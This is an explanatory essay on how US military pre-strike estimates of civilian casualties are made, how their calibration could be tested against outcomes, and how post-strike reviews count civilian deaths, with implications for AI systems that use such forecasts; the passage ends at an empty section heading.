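# How accurate military forecasts of civilian harm are, and whether AI systems should rely on them

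## What it means for a forecast of civilian deaths to be calibrated

Before many air strikes, military staff estimate how many civilians the strike will kill or injure. The estimate helps a commander decide whether to go ahead, which weapon to use and who has to approve the attack. United States forces call it a collateral damage estimate (CDE), and most of the public evidence is about US estimates. A CDE is a forecast, so anyone with records of the estimate and the actual casualties can compare the two. How often are these estimates right, and what does that mean for an AI system that uses them?

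Machines already play a large part in targeting. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that searches satellite, drone and sensor data for potential targets, supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. An officer who has seen estimates of civilian deaths fail can discount the next one, but a program that compares the estimate with a limit, or adds it to a running total, uses it unchanged unless its designers have built in a correction.

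### Collateral damage and the proportionality rule

Collateral damage is unintended harm to civilians and civilian objects, such as homes and schools, during an attack on a lawful military target. Lawyers call such harm "incidental". Sari (2025), in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, takes this to mean an unwanted side effect of an attack on a military objective, however large. He is answering the scholar Luigi Daniele, who holds that harm stops being incidental once it becomes the main effect of the attack. A separate, absolute rule prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians.

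The rule that limits collateral damage is proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are "excessive" relative to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (text reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*). The United States has not joined the protocol, but Gillard (2018) reports in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* general agreement that the rule is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

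The rule contains no number. Gillard argues that "expected" does not imply any particular degree of certainty, and that foreseeable but unlikely harm still counts, though a commander gives it less weight. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, also argue against treating certainty as one fixed threshold. A forecast of civilian deaths therefore informs the legal judgement but does not settle it.

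Both "expected" and "anticipated" refer to the time before the attack. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) relied on those words when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the siege of Sarajevo. ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003) summarizes the test as whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The judges cited a German declaration that such decisions should not be judged in hindsight. The Department of Defense likewise says commanders may act on good-faith assessments of the information available at the time.

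A terrible result therefore does not prove that an attack was unlawful. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets two conditions for incidental harm to be lawful, neither of which depends on the eventual death toll. The attacker must have taken all feasible precautions and must not have expected the harm to be excessive.

A terrible result also does not prove that the forecast was bad. In March 2017 an American strike in Mosul killed 105 civilians, by the military's later count. American forces had not known that civilians were there, according to Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*. That is strong reason to ask what they should have known. But if a method correctly gives each strike a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster, a force that carries out thousands of strikes should still expect one eventually. A single case cannot show whether the true chance was one in a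 thousand or one in ten.

A pattern of outcomes does matter legally. Former military personnel writing in Just Security say that the actual harm matters where it bears on how reasonable the attacker's analysis was at the time. Gillard adds that a military must use the information it has, even if the law did not require it to collect that information. So if a military knows that civilians regularly die in strikes forecast to kill none, it can hardly go on expecting no deaths. It has to look at many strikes together to find out whether this is happening.

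### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Forecasts are calibrated if they agree with outcomes over many cases. Strikes with a forecast of two civilian deaths should kill two civilians on average, strikes with a forecast of ten should kill ten, and so on for every number that the forecasters issue. In symbols, if X is the forecast and Y is the number of deaths, calibration requires

E(Y | X = x) = x for every value x,

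where the left side is the mean number of deaths among strikes with forecast x. Statisticians call this auto-calibration, the term in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026). Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, put it more simply: the user can take a calibrated forecast at face value.

A forecast can be calibrated without being right about any particular strike. If half of the strikes with a forecast of two deaths kill nobody and the other half kill four people each, the forecast is wrong every time but perfectly calibrated, because the strikes kill two people on average.

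Calibration is also different from discrimination, the statistical term for the ability to rank strikes by danger. According to *Developing clinical prediction models* (2024), good discrimination for outcomes on a numerical scale means that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. A method that always forecast a tenth of a strike's true expected deaths would rank strikes perfectly but understate the deaths tenfold. A method that forecasts the overall average for every strike is calibrated but useless for choosing between two targets.

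Two models can rank patients by risk almost equally well but classify very different numbers of them as high-risk if one is poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two models of heart disease risk that other researchers compared on two million British patients. The models scored 0.771 and 0.776 for ranking, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors commonly considered a ten-year risk of 20% high. At that threshold, the well-calibrated model classified 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 as high-risk, while the other, which overestimated risk, classified 206.

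Militaries also use thresholds like this. Just Security gives the example of a strike estimated to kill two civilians, which the rules might require a one-star commander to approve. If the estimates are too low, dangerous strikes will stay below the threshold, no matter how well the method ranks strikes by danger.

### The grouping test

The test for calibration follows from the definition:

- sort the strikes into groups by their forecast, made before the strike;
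- work out the mean forecast and the mean number of deaths in each group; and
- compare the two.

If forecasts take many values, strikes can be grouped by ranges of forecast deaths, such as three to five. A reliability diagram plots each group's mean death toll against its mean forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal, and points above it show groups of strikes that killed more civilians on average than forecast.

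In an invented example, a military carries out 1,000 strikes, each with a forecast of zero civilian deaths. Of these, 800 kill no civilians and 200 kill three each, for a total of 600 deaths and an average of 0.6 per strike. A spokesperson could truthfully claim that the forecasts were 80% accurate, but a program that added them up would have predicted no civilian deaths from the whole campaign.

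The comparison has to be made group by group, because errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose the same military also carries out 300 strikes that are each forecast to kill four civilians but kill two on average.

| Forecast per strike | Strikes | Deaths forecast | Actual deaths | Mean actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 600 | 2.0 |
| All | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.92 |

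The totals match exactly, but the forecasts for both groups are wrong. Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration. The weakest, "mean calibration", requires only that the totals agree. The grouping test checks the third level. The fourth requires the forecasts to be right for every possible combination of inputs, which for strikes means every mix of weapon, building and time of day. They regard this level as utopian.

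Average absolute error is a poor substitute for a calibration test when most outcomes are zero or close to it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 forecasts of a quantity that was usually small and occasionally large. One forecaster knew the process and always gave the true mean, while another always answered 0.05. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97. The informed forecaster had a much lower average squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, at 5.07 against 7.61.

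The same thing happens with the 1,000 strikes. A forecast of zero misses by 0.6 deaths on average, while the calibrated forecast of 0.6 misses by 0.96. The order reverses with average squared error, which is 1.8 for zero and 1.44 for 0.6. A military that scored its estimators by average absolute error would reward them for forecasting zero.

### "Zero expected" and "near certainty"

The reversal happens because average error favours forecasts of the median, the middle outcome when all possible outcomes are put in order, while squared error favours forecasts of the mean. Gneiting concludes that nobody can properly evaluate a single-number forecast without knowing which summary of the possible outcomes the forecaster meant to give.

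"Zero civilian deaths expected" has at least three readings, and the invented strikes do not fare equally under them:

- As a median, zero is correct, since more than half of the strikes killed nobody.
- As an exact mean it is false, and one death anywhere in the group would have made it so, because no strike can kill fewer than zero people to balance the account.
- As a mean rounded to the nearest whole number it is also false, since 0.6 rounds to one.

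Public descriptions of the American figure do not make clear which reading applies. Just Security describes it as the number of civilians who "may be injured or killed", which could be a mean, a most likely value or an upper limit. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) offers a way to infer the intended summary from past forecasts and outcomes, but the method needs the same records as the grouping test. Anyone who wants to add forecasts together needs means, because the sum of the means for 1,000 strikes is the expected number of deaths from all of them, which is not true of medians.

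"Near certainty" raises a similar difficulty. In 2013 the Obama administration required near certainty that counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities would not kill or injure civilians. Nobody can check that standard against a record of strikes until it is expressed as a rate. If near certainty means 99%, at most about 10 of every 1,000 approved strikes should harm a civilian, and if it means 95%, at most about 50. The invented strikes fail either standard, since 200 of them harmed civilians. Medicine judges probabilities the same way. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026) explains that a predicted 10% risk of death is right if about 10% of the patients with that prediction die.

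A rate also lets us work out how much evidence a claim needs. If one strike in a hundred harms civilians, there is about a 5% chance that 300 strikes in a row will harm none. A few dozen strikes without civilian harm are therefore very weak support for a claim that 99% of strikes harm no civilians.

NATO's "zero civilian casualty allowance" for its Libya operation, which Gillard mentions, was a limit on what commanders could accept, not a forecast. But if commanders apply such a limit strictly, every strike they approve in the campaign has a forecast of zero civilian casualties.

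### What a test needs

*Civilian Casualties*, the Just Security article that describes the Mosul strike, said in 2018 that the United States had never calibrated its formal estimation process against real-world data. It acknowledged that a study might find both overestimates and underestimates. Such a study needs recorded forecasts, reliable data on outcomes, and a sample of strikes chosen without regard to their outcomes.

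Checking calibration requires forecasts made before the strike, including forecasts of zero, and a record of whether each one covers deaths alone or deaths and injuries together. In August 2026 the United States accepted that its April 2025 strikes on the Yemeni port of Ras Isa had killed 80 civilians and injured 171, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). A forecast of 251 killed and injured would have matched that total exactly, but it would seem about three times too high if compared with the deaths alone.

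Reliable data on outcomes are harder to get, because militaries miss many of the deaths they cause. If investigators found only half of the 600 deaths in the invented example, the group's recorded mean would fall to 0.3, and a forecast of "zero" would look like a correctly rounded mean. The records may also be getting worse. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cut staff who worked on protecting civilians and scrapped a records database.

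Selecting strikes by their forecast doesn't bias a calibration test, because the test already groups them that way, but selecting them by outcome does. A file containing only the 200 fatal strikes would show every forecast of zero to be wrong by three deaths, five times the true gap. A file containing only strikes that nobody complained about could show no error at all.

Even a fair sample of strikes can be too small to measure calibration. For yes-or-no outcomes, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. Calibration is harder to measure for death tolls, because a few strikes can account for most of the deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025. Of these, 148 died in two incidents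 in Yemen, during a campaign of more than 1,000 strikes. If each incident had been a single strike in a list of 1,000, a random sample of 100 would have missed both about four times in five.

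## How a pre-strike estimate is made

The United States military sets out its method in instruction 3160.01, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, issue to every command. The 2009 and 2015 versions, both titled *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, are public. The Pentagon has not published later versions in full, including one from July 2024 cited in the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). The course still teaches the same five levels of analysis as the public versions, so the basic structure has probably stayed the same.

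The method comes down to five questions that staff must answer before an attack:

- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects?
- Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
- If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
- Would the harm be excessive relative to the military advantage, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

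Only the fourth question asks for a number, and a commander can approve a strike without anyone having to answer it.

### The no-strike list

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of protected places that its forces may not attack unless their status changes. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the core categories include hospitals, schools, refugee camps, dams, water supplies, nuclear power plants, religious sites and embassies. Staff must check every target against the latest list before an attack.

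A listed place can become a lawful target if the enemy uses it for military purposes. The regional commander or a delegate then has to take it off the list and record when and why. Staff can skip this step if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from the place.

Analysts must also search images of the area for protected places that are not on the list. Under the 2015 version, they must warn the commander of the extra risk if they have no images less than 90 days old. The 2009 version allowed images up to 180 days old if nothing suggested that the area had changed.

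### The five levels

The analyst next checks whether anything civilian is inside the hazard area around the target. This area is set by the collateral effects radius, the distance from the point of impact within which planners expect a weapon to harm people or structures. If nothing civilian is inside, the result is "low" and the analysis can normally stop. Otherwise, the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which usually means a smaller hazard area and tighter restrictions on the attack.

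| Level | What the analyst considers | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The largest radius for guided weapons | Guided weapons only |
| 3 | The radius for a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead and fuze |
| 4 | Blast damage to nearby buildings, given how they are built | That warhead, normally exploding underground or inside the target |
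| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | A strike at or below the casualty limit |

Some targets need a Level 5 estimate whatever the earlier levels show. These include dual-use targets, which have both a military and a civilian function, and targets where the enemy is using civilians as human shields. Strikes that could release toxic chemicals or cause flooding also need a Level 5 estimate if planners cannot prevent these effects. So do strikes where an outdoor gathering place, such as a park or a stadium, lies inside the Level 3 hazard area.

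The radius has two parts: the distance that the weapon's effects reach and an allowance for error. The allowance combines two kinds of inaccuracy:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Delivery error is the distance from the aimpoint within which 90% of weapons land. Location error is the distance from the target's estimated coordinates within which its true position lies 90% of the time. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 6 and 8 metres would give a total of 10 metres. The tables generally assume the least accurate guidance system available for each guided warhead, and they round the radius up.

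A "low" result still allows some risk. At Levels 1 to 3, the radius ends where a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, it ends where the blast would do less than 1% structural damage to a building. At that level, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors and that falling masonry is the main danger.

Suppose ten people are standing just outside a Level 3 hazard area, each with a 5% chance of a serious wound. The expected number of seriously wounded is 0.5, but the analyst records "low" and produces no casualty figure. This complicates any test of calibration, because researchers have to decide what forecast to assign to a strike whose assessment stopped before Level 5. Zero would be too low, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the risk as "very low" at Level 2 and "slightly elevated" at Level 4.

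Planners can shrink or move the hazard area. They can delay the fuze so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target, shift the aimpoint, or change the direction of attack, since most fragments fly forward. They can also take account of walls and buildings that shield civilians. A fifth technique is to explode the weapon in the air, which protects buildings but increases the danger to anyone outdoors.

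### From floor space to casualties

At Level 5 the analyst estimates casualties from the size of the nearby buildings and the number of people who are usually in them. For each building or outdoor area, the formula is

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

The affected area is the floor space inside the hazard area, counting every storey. The number of people comes from a table of more than two dozen kinds of place, including apartment blocks, schools, restaurants and warehouses, with separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The published table is blank, and regional commands fill it in for the countries in their regions. If analysts have better information, for instance from watching a building's daily routine, they can use that instead.

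The casualty factor, which is always either 1 or 0.25, is the share of those people who are likely to be killed or injured. It is 1 for people outdoors and for dual-use targets. For other buildings, it is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the weapon's effects reach the building only in the outer half.

In an invented example, planners want to bomb a command post with three civilian buildings nearby.

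| Building | Floor area (sq ft) | Share affected | People per 1,000 sq ft (day / night) | Casualty factor | Casualties (day / night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartments | 8,000 | 25% | 1 / 3 | 1 | 2 / 6 |
| School | 20,000 | 20% | 10 / 0 | 0.25 | 10 / 0 |
| Shop | 2,000 | 50% | 5 / 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.25 / 0.1 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | | 14 / 7 |

For the apartments at night, the affected area is 2,000 square feet, so the estimate is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. The analyst adds up the estimates for all the buildings, includes any known human shields and casualties that specialists expect from chemicals or flooding, and rounds up to a whole number. With a casualty limit of 10, the strike would count as "low" provided it took place at night. "Low" at this level means that the estimate is within the limit, however high the limit is.

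The example also shows how sensitive the estimate is to its inputs. If displaced families had doubled the number of people in the apartments, the night figure should have been 13, which is over the limit. For an analyst who needs to get below a limit, an obvious first step is to move the aimpoint slightly. If the apartments were then only in the outer half of the radius, the casualty factor would drop to 0.25 and the night estimate would fall from seven to two, even with the same affected area.

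The American figure is best understood as a rough mean with some deliberate caution added. The formula multiplies the number of people present by the share likely to be hurt, which suggests a mean, but the rounding and the cautious radii push the result upwards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2009 against presenting it as an expected casualty count.

The figure covers injuries as well as deaths. The fourth question in the 2009 version is how many civilians the attack will injure or kill, and the glossary definitions of "casualty" in both versions include the wounded.

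Rounding up also makes an estimate of zero rare at Level 5. Even a total of 0.1 becomes 1, so the worksheet gives zero only when the analyst assumes that no civilians are in any of the affected places.

### Analysts and their software

Trained analysts make the formal estimates, usually in an operations centre. The Joint Targeting School's qualification course takes about 40 hours over five days, including 18.5 hours of lectures and 12 of practical exercises. Students must score at least 80% in both a practical and a written exam, and anyone who fails either has to retake the whole course. Graduates then need certification from the command where they will work, which checks that they know the local rules and can make correct estimates under supervision. Analysts who make no estimates for a year have to certify again.

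The training is designed to make analysts consistent. The 2009 version required a student's casualty estimate to be within 10% of the approved answer. This is a sensible way to check whether two analysts would fill in the same worksheet alike, but the approved answer comes from the method itself, not from a count of people hurt in a real strike.

Students also learn about the software DCiDE (Digital Precision Strike Suite Collateral Damage Estimation). The course introduces automated estimation in a one-hour lesson after the exams, and students don't have to pass a test on it. In the practical exam, they may use an electronic worksheet or a calculator, and those who choose the calculator get 15 more minutes. Defense Daily reports that the military later built DCiDE into a larger program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which the Pentagon describes as more streamlined and automated.

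Defense Daily calls DCiDE an algorithm, which is fair if the word means a fixed series of calculations. It does not decide whether to strike, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff list the estimate as one of several things for a commander to weigh, alongside the law, the mission and the risk to friendly forces. They designed the method to work with or without software. Automation makes the arithmetic faster and more reliable, but a program that uses the same tables and assumptions will reproduce any errors in them.

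Several American allies teach the same method. The Joint Targeting School lists schools in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands that use its course materials, as well as a NATO centre in Britain and France's national targeting centre at Creil. French analysts who train at Creil therefore learn the American levels and worksheet. But national doctrine and orders determine how many expected casualties a French commander may accept and who has to approve a French strike.

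### Hurried strikes

When time is short, troops can make what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a field estimate. An aircrew member, a forward observer or a controller who directs aircraft from the ground typically makes the estimate. They usually give the result verbally, and someone should write it down for later review. Level 4 analysis is not normally allowed in a field estimate, and at least one person in the approval chain must be a certified analyst. The 2015 version describes field estimates as a "degraded mode" that can increase the risk.

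The method requires no estimate for attacks with tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft cannon and small rockets, because the danger from these weapons comes mainly from where the rounds land. It also does not restrict self-defence, including when troops are already in a firefight. Under the instruction, commanders should not delay an attack on a lawful target solely because of the method.

Records of formal estimates will therefore contain mostly planned strikes. Even if those estimates proved well calibrated, we could infer little from that about attacks that troops called in under fire.

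### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that actual results may differ from the estimate, and they list several things that the method does not cover:

- **Passers-by.** The estimate leaves out pedestrians, passing cars and anyone else whose presence planners cannot predict with reasonable certainty.
- **Malfunctions.** The method assumes that weapons and their guidance systems work as designed, and that crews deliver them as planned.
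- **Secondary explosions.** If a strike sets off ammunition or fuel at the site, the estimate does not include the people hurt by the second blast.
- **Unusual terrain.** The tables assume rolling ground and soft soil. On flat, open ground the dangerous distance can be much greater.

The 2009 version did not list secondary explosions among its exclusions. The 2015 version added them on the grounds that nobody could consistently measure or predict them, and told commanders to keep the extra risk in mind.

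Fifteen months later, a secondary explosion contributed to the disaster in Mosul. According to the military's account in Defense Daily, the American bomb killed two snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the strike would have refused if he had known how many civilians were inside.

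Leaving out passers-by and secondary explosions can only make an estimate too low. Ignoring malfunctions could make it too low or too high, since a bomb that fails to explode may kill nobody. The rounding and the generous radii raise the estimate. Nobody can tell from the instruction alone which errors are larger, so data from real strikes is needed to find out.

The most important omission is misidentification of the target, which causes most collateral damage incidents according to both versions. The method requires a positive identification before the analysis can continue, but under the 2015 version, this is not the analyst's job. The analyst only confirms that someone has made the identification, then calculates the harm around the chosen target. If the identification is wrong, a correct calculation can still misstate the civilian harm.

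### People who do not count as collateral

The estimate also leaves out anyone planners consider a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use a separate term, "additional damage", for unintended harm to enemy fighters and their property. A bomb expected to kill only its intended target and three other people planners have classified as fighters therefore has a collateral estimate of zero.

The estimate also depends on how planners classify buildings. The worksheet has lines for nearby civilian places and for dual-use targets. The 2009 version counts everyone inside a dual-use target as a civilian unless analysts have made their own estimate of who is there, and the 2015 version has a similar rule. A purely military target gets no line, though analysts add any human shields they know about. If planners mistake a family's home for a barracks, the estimate can be zero even with the family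 inside.

Defense Daily describes a strike decision that depended entirely on this kind of classification. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an American drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car with four people around him. A military lawyer said that they were civilians and that American forces could not shoot. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, insisted that they were bodyguards. The number of civilians at risk was therefore either four or zero, depending on who was right. Omar drove away, and the Americans never caught him.

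### The non-combatant cutoff value

Gersten says that this failure led US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, to agree on casualty limits in advance. The limit became known as the non-combatant cutoff value (NCV), the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Under the instruction, analysts compared the NCV with the worksheet total, which includes injuries, although people often describe the NCV as a number of deaths.

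The value determined who was responsible for deciding on a strike, but not whether the strike was lawful. Under the 2015 version, a strike above the value needed approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that power. The value varied by war and by target. It was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. According to Gersten, it was also 30 for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander. For most targets, it was zero during much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016.

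The Pentagon removed cutoff values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Joint Targeting School's 2026 syllabus does not mention them, though a short course outline might omit them anyway.

Supporters of removal have three arguments. Gersten argues that a fixed number cannot capture a judgement that commanders spend their careers learning to make and often have to make in seconds. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, says that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires. He also thinks it prolongs wars, which gives groups such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, points out that the military does not check its estimates against actual deaths. He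 questions whether a limit is useful if nobody can trust the estimate it applies to.

Defenders of the value say it made commanders stop and think. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, calls it a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about how much harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that checks matter most in air campaigns, where the people who order strikes have little contact with the people on the ground. He also said lower limits have coincided with fewer civilian deaths.

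Woods may be right about the pattern, but the effect of the limit is hard to separate from the effects of other events at the time. For example, the military relaxed its rules in the middle of the battle for Mosul, and fighting in a crowded city would have killed more civilians under any limit.

Gersten recalls asking Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, for permission to exceed the limit, and says that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". If so, the limit slowed those strikes but did not stop any of them. But his account leaves out the strikes that officers dropped or redesigned because they did not want to ask for permission.

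Garlasco's objection is the strongest, but it is at least as good a reason to correct the estimates as to abolish the limit. If the estimates are unreliable, they are still unreliable when a commander uses them without a formal limit, and a superior is less likely to question them. Woods told Defense Daily that he would worry less about the limit's removal if the military had calibrated its estimates properly and commanders learned from their mistakes.

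## How civilian deaths are counted after a strike

To check an estimate, someone has to establish how many civilians the strike killed, which is often harder than making the estimate. The bodies may lie under rubble in territory that the enemy controls, and the survivors may not know whose aircraft dropped the bomb. Most figures come from the military's own casualty assessments, from monitoring groups that collect reports published online, or from investigators who visit the site. All of these methods miss some deaths and can misclassify both civilians and fighters.

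A method's detection rate is the share of actual civilian deaths it records. This rate varies from strike to strike and depends partly on the military's pre-strike estimate of civilian deaths. If a military always recorded 40% of the civilian deaths it caused, researchers could correct its counts by dividing each recorded total by 0.4, but they can't do this when the rate varies.

### From allegation to verdict

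The best public evidence on American assessments of civilian harm comes from files that the journalist Azmat Khan obtained by suing the Pentagon. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) covers more than 1,300 of these files, which assess allegations of civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military judged just over 200 of the allegations credible and about 1,100 non-credible. Most of the allegations came from Airwars, a British organisation that tracks civilian harm using open sources, and others came from news reports, social media or the units that carried out the strikes.

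The military has since revised the procedure. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, the Pentagon's account to Congress of its operations in 2025, describes four main steps:

1. Staff check that the allegation gives a date, a time and a specific location, and that it points to possible harm by American forces. If details are missing, they try to get them from whoever made the allegation.
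2. They search for American operations that match the time and place. If they find none, they can recommend closing the case.
3. A unit with no direct part in the strike reviews mission records, video and intelligence, along with news reports, social media and evidence from outside organisations. It may also interview witnesses.
4. The unit judges whether the strike more likely than not harmed civilians, and a commander approves the result or sends it back.

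The third step corrects a weakness in the older system, which often let units investigate themselves. After an allegation about a strike near Raqqa in December 2016, a special operations unit reviewed its own strikes and reported in a single paragraph that it had found no evidence of civilian casualties.

In the Iraq and Syria files, "credible" means that a strike more likely than not harmed civilians. "Non-credible" means that reviewers could not establish this, not that they found the allegation false. Suppose a military receives 100 allegations of five deaths each, and each has a 40% chance of being true. The expected death toll is 200, but the official count is zero because no allegation meets the standard. If each allegation had a 60% chance of being true, the official count would be 500 and the expected toll 300. The standard can therefore make the count too low or too high. But non-credible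 verdicts outnumbered credible ones five to one in these files, so there were far more opportunities to miss real deaths than to count false ones.

The files are still useful for testing estimates because they often draw on both the pre-strike casualty estimate and evidence of what happened. Their main limitation is that the military opened a file only when someone reported harm.

### Allegations without a matching strike

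The military rejected most allegations before anyone looked at a video. Hathaway and Khan found that it closed more than half of the cases it deemed non-credible because it had no record of a strike in the area, and about another quarter because the allegation lacked details, such as a specific location or a date within a 48-hour window.

The lack of a matching strike is a good reason to close a case if the search is thorough and the log is accurate. Russian, Syrian and Iraqi aircraft were bombing the same countries, so some of these allegations probably concerned their strikes. But the logs were unreliable. One officer wrote in a case file that the strike log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes".

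Hathaway and Khan also checked coordinates that the military had given Airwars for strikes it accepted had harmed civilians. For a strike in Mosul in April 2016 that killed eight, the coordinates were more than eight kilometres off, on the wrong side of the city. For another strike in March 2016, they were more than two kilometres off. For a third, which probably hit a cotton gin north of Raqqa, the coordinates were for a field more than 100 kilometres southeast of the city, although the military had described them as accurate to within 100 metres. Some of these errors may have been made when someone copied the coordinates for Airwars. If the errors were in the military's log, searching it for strikes near the true locations would have missed these.

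At least one search failed in this way. The military rejected an allegation that a February 2017 strike in Mosul's al-Shifa district had killed dozens of people, saying it had made no strikes there at the time. It then opened a second file on the same incident, found the strike and accepted that ten civilians had died.

Other searches failed because the reviewer looked in the wrong place. After a report that a strike had hit a funeral in al-Shifa, an officer searched for strikes only around the nearest cemetery. Muslim funerals rarely take place at cemeteries, and the video attached to the allegation showed the entrance to a house. The officer found no strikes and closed the case. The military then announced that it had reviewed "strike video", although the file contains no record of such a review.

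Deaths are also hardest to record under such a rule where bombing is heaviest, because an allegation can match too many strikes. The military rejected an allegation about deaths on 17 March 2017 near a hospital in Mosul's Jadida district because staff could not narrow down the strikes without the exact time of day. An American bomb killed 105 civilians in the same district that day.

Under the current procedure, staff should search "appropriately sized" windows of time and place. But the Pentagon's internal watchdog, DoD OIG (2026), found that the Joint Staff's guidance omitted the planned minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. It also found that few commands had practised using their assessment teams and that the staff lacked training.

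### What the cameras missed

When reviewers found a matching strike, they relied almost entirely on video. The clips often lasted only seconds or minutes, too short to show survivors climbing out of a collapsed building or rescuers recovering bodies. Rescuers often waited to approach because they feared a second strike. Smoke, roofs, trees and market awnings also hid people from cameras overhead. The military films strikes mainly to see whether the weapon damaged its target, so nobody had chosen the angle or length of the footage to show civilians.

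In June 2016 an American strike hit a target on a motorcycle in Iraq. Reviewers saw two civilians in the footage from before the strike and concluded that the strike had injured two. Reporters who later investigated on the ground found that it had killed five and injured four, most of them in places the camera could not have shown.

Reviewers sometimes had no video. One reviewer looking into an allegation of 12 deaths in al-Bab, Syria, found three strikes in the area but no footage or chat logs from any of them, and recommended closing the case. Another officer, reviewing a strike in West Mosul, had a few seconds of film that showed no casualties and was about to reject the allegation. After several more requests, the officer obtained a longer recording that showed the blast reaching civilians. The officer wrote that without the longer recording there would have been too little evidence to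 find the allegation credible.

Hathaway and Khan found one case in the collection in which officials visited the site of a strike, and one other in which officials directly interviewed survivors or witnesses. The visit was to Mosul's Jadida district, after the March 2017 bombing. A former senior official told Khan that, inside the military, "you would almost never know" if an estimate had been wrong.

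### How a forecast can hide its own error

No one in the military was routinely assigned to look for civilian harm after a strike. Hathaway and Khan found that reviews often began only after someone alleged harm, particularly when planners had expected no civilians nearby.

The evidence used to check a forecast depends partly on the forecast itself. If the estimate is zero, the crew has little reason to keep filming, and the analysts have little reason to search the footage for casualties. They are then less likely to report any, so any file on the strike is more likely to agree with the estimate, even if the estimate was wrong.

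In symbols, if d(x) is the detection rate for strikes with forecast x, and nobody records false deaths, then

recorded mean = d(x) × true mean.

The invented campaign from the first section, with 1,000 forecasts of zero deaths and 300 forecasts of four, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the military detects 10% of the deaths from strikes where it expected none and 80% of the deaths from strikes where it expected four.

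| Forecast per strike | True mean deaths | Detection rate | Recorded mean deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 10% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 80% | 1.6 |

The forecasts of zero now look almost perfect. The military forecast 1,200 deaths and caused 1,200, but it recorded only 540. An analyst who trusted the records would conclude that the military overestimates civilian deaths more than twofold, and lowering the estimates in response would make them less accurate.

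Strike records alone cannot show how many civilian deaths went undetected. A recorded average of 0.06 deaths per strike could come from strikes that kill 0.06 civilians on average, with every death detected, or from strikes that kill 0.6 on average, with only 10% of deaths detected. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to examine a random sample of strikes, all with equal care.

Allegations from outside the military make the count less circular, because a family posting photographs of its dead does not know the military's estimate. Some circularity remains because the military's verdict on an allegation still depends on whether it has enough footage.

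### Counting from open sources

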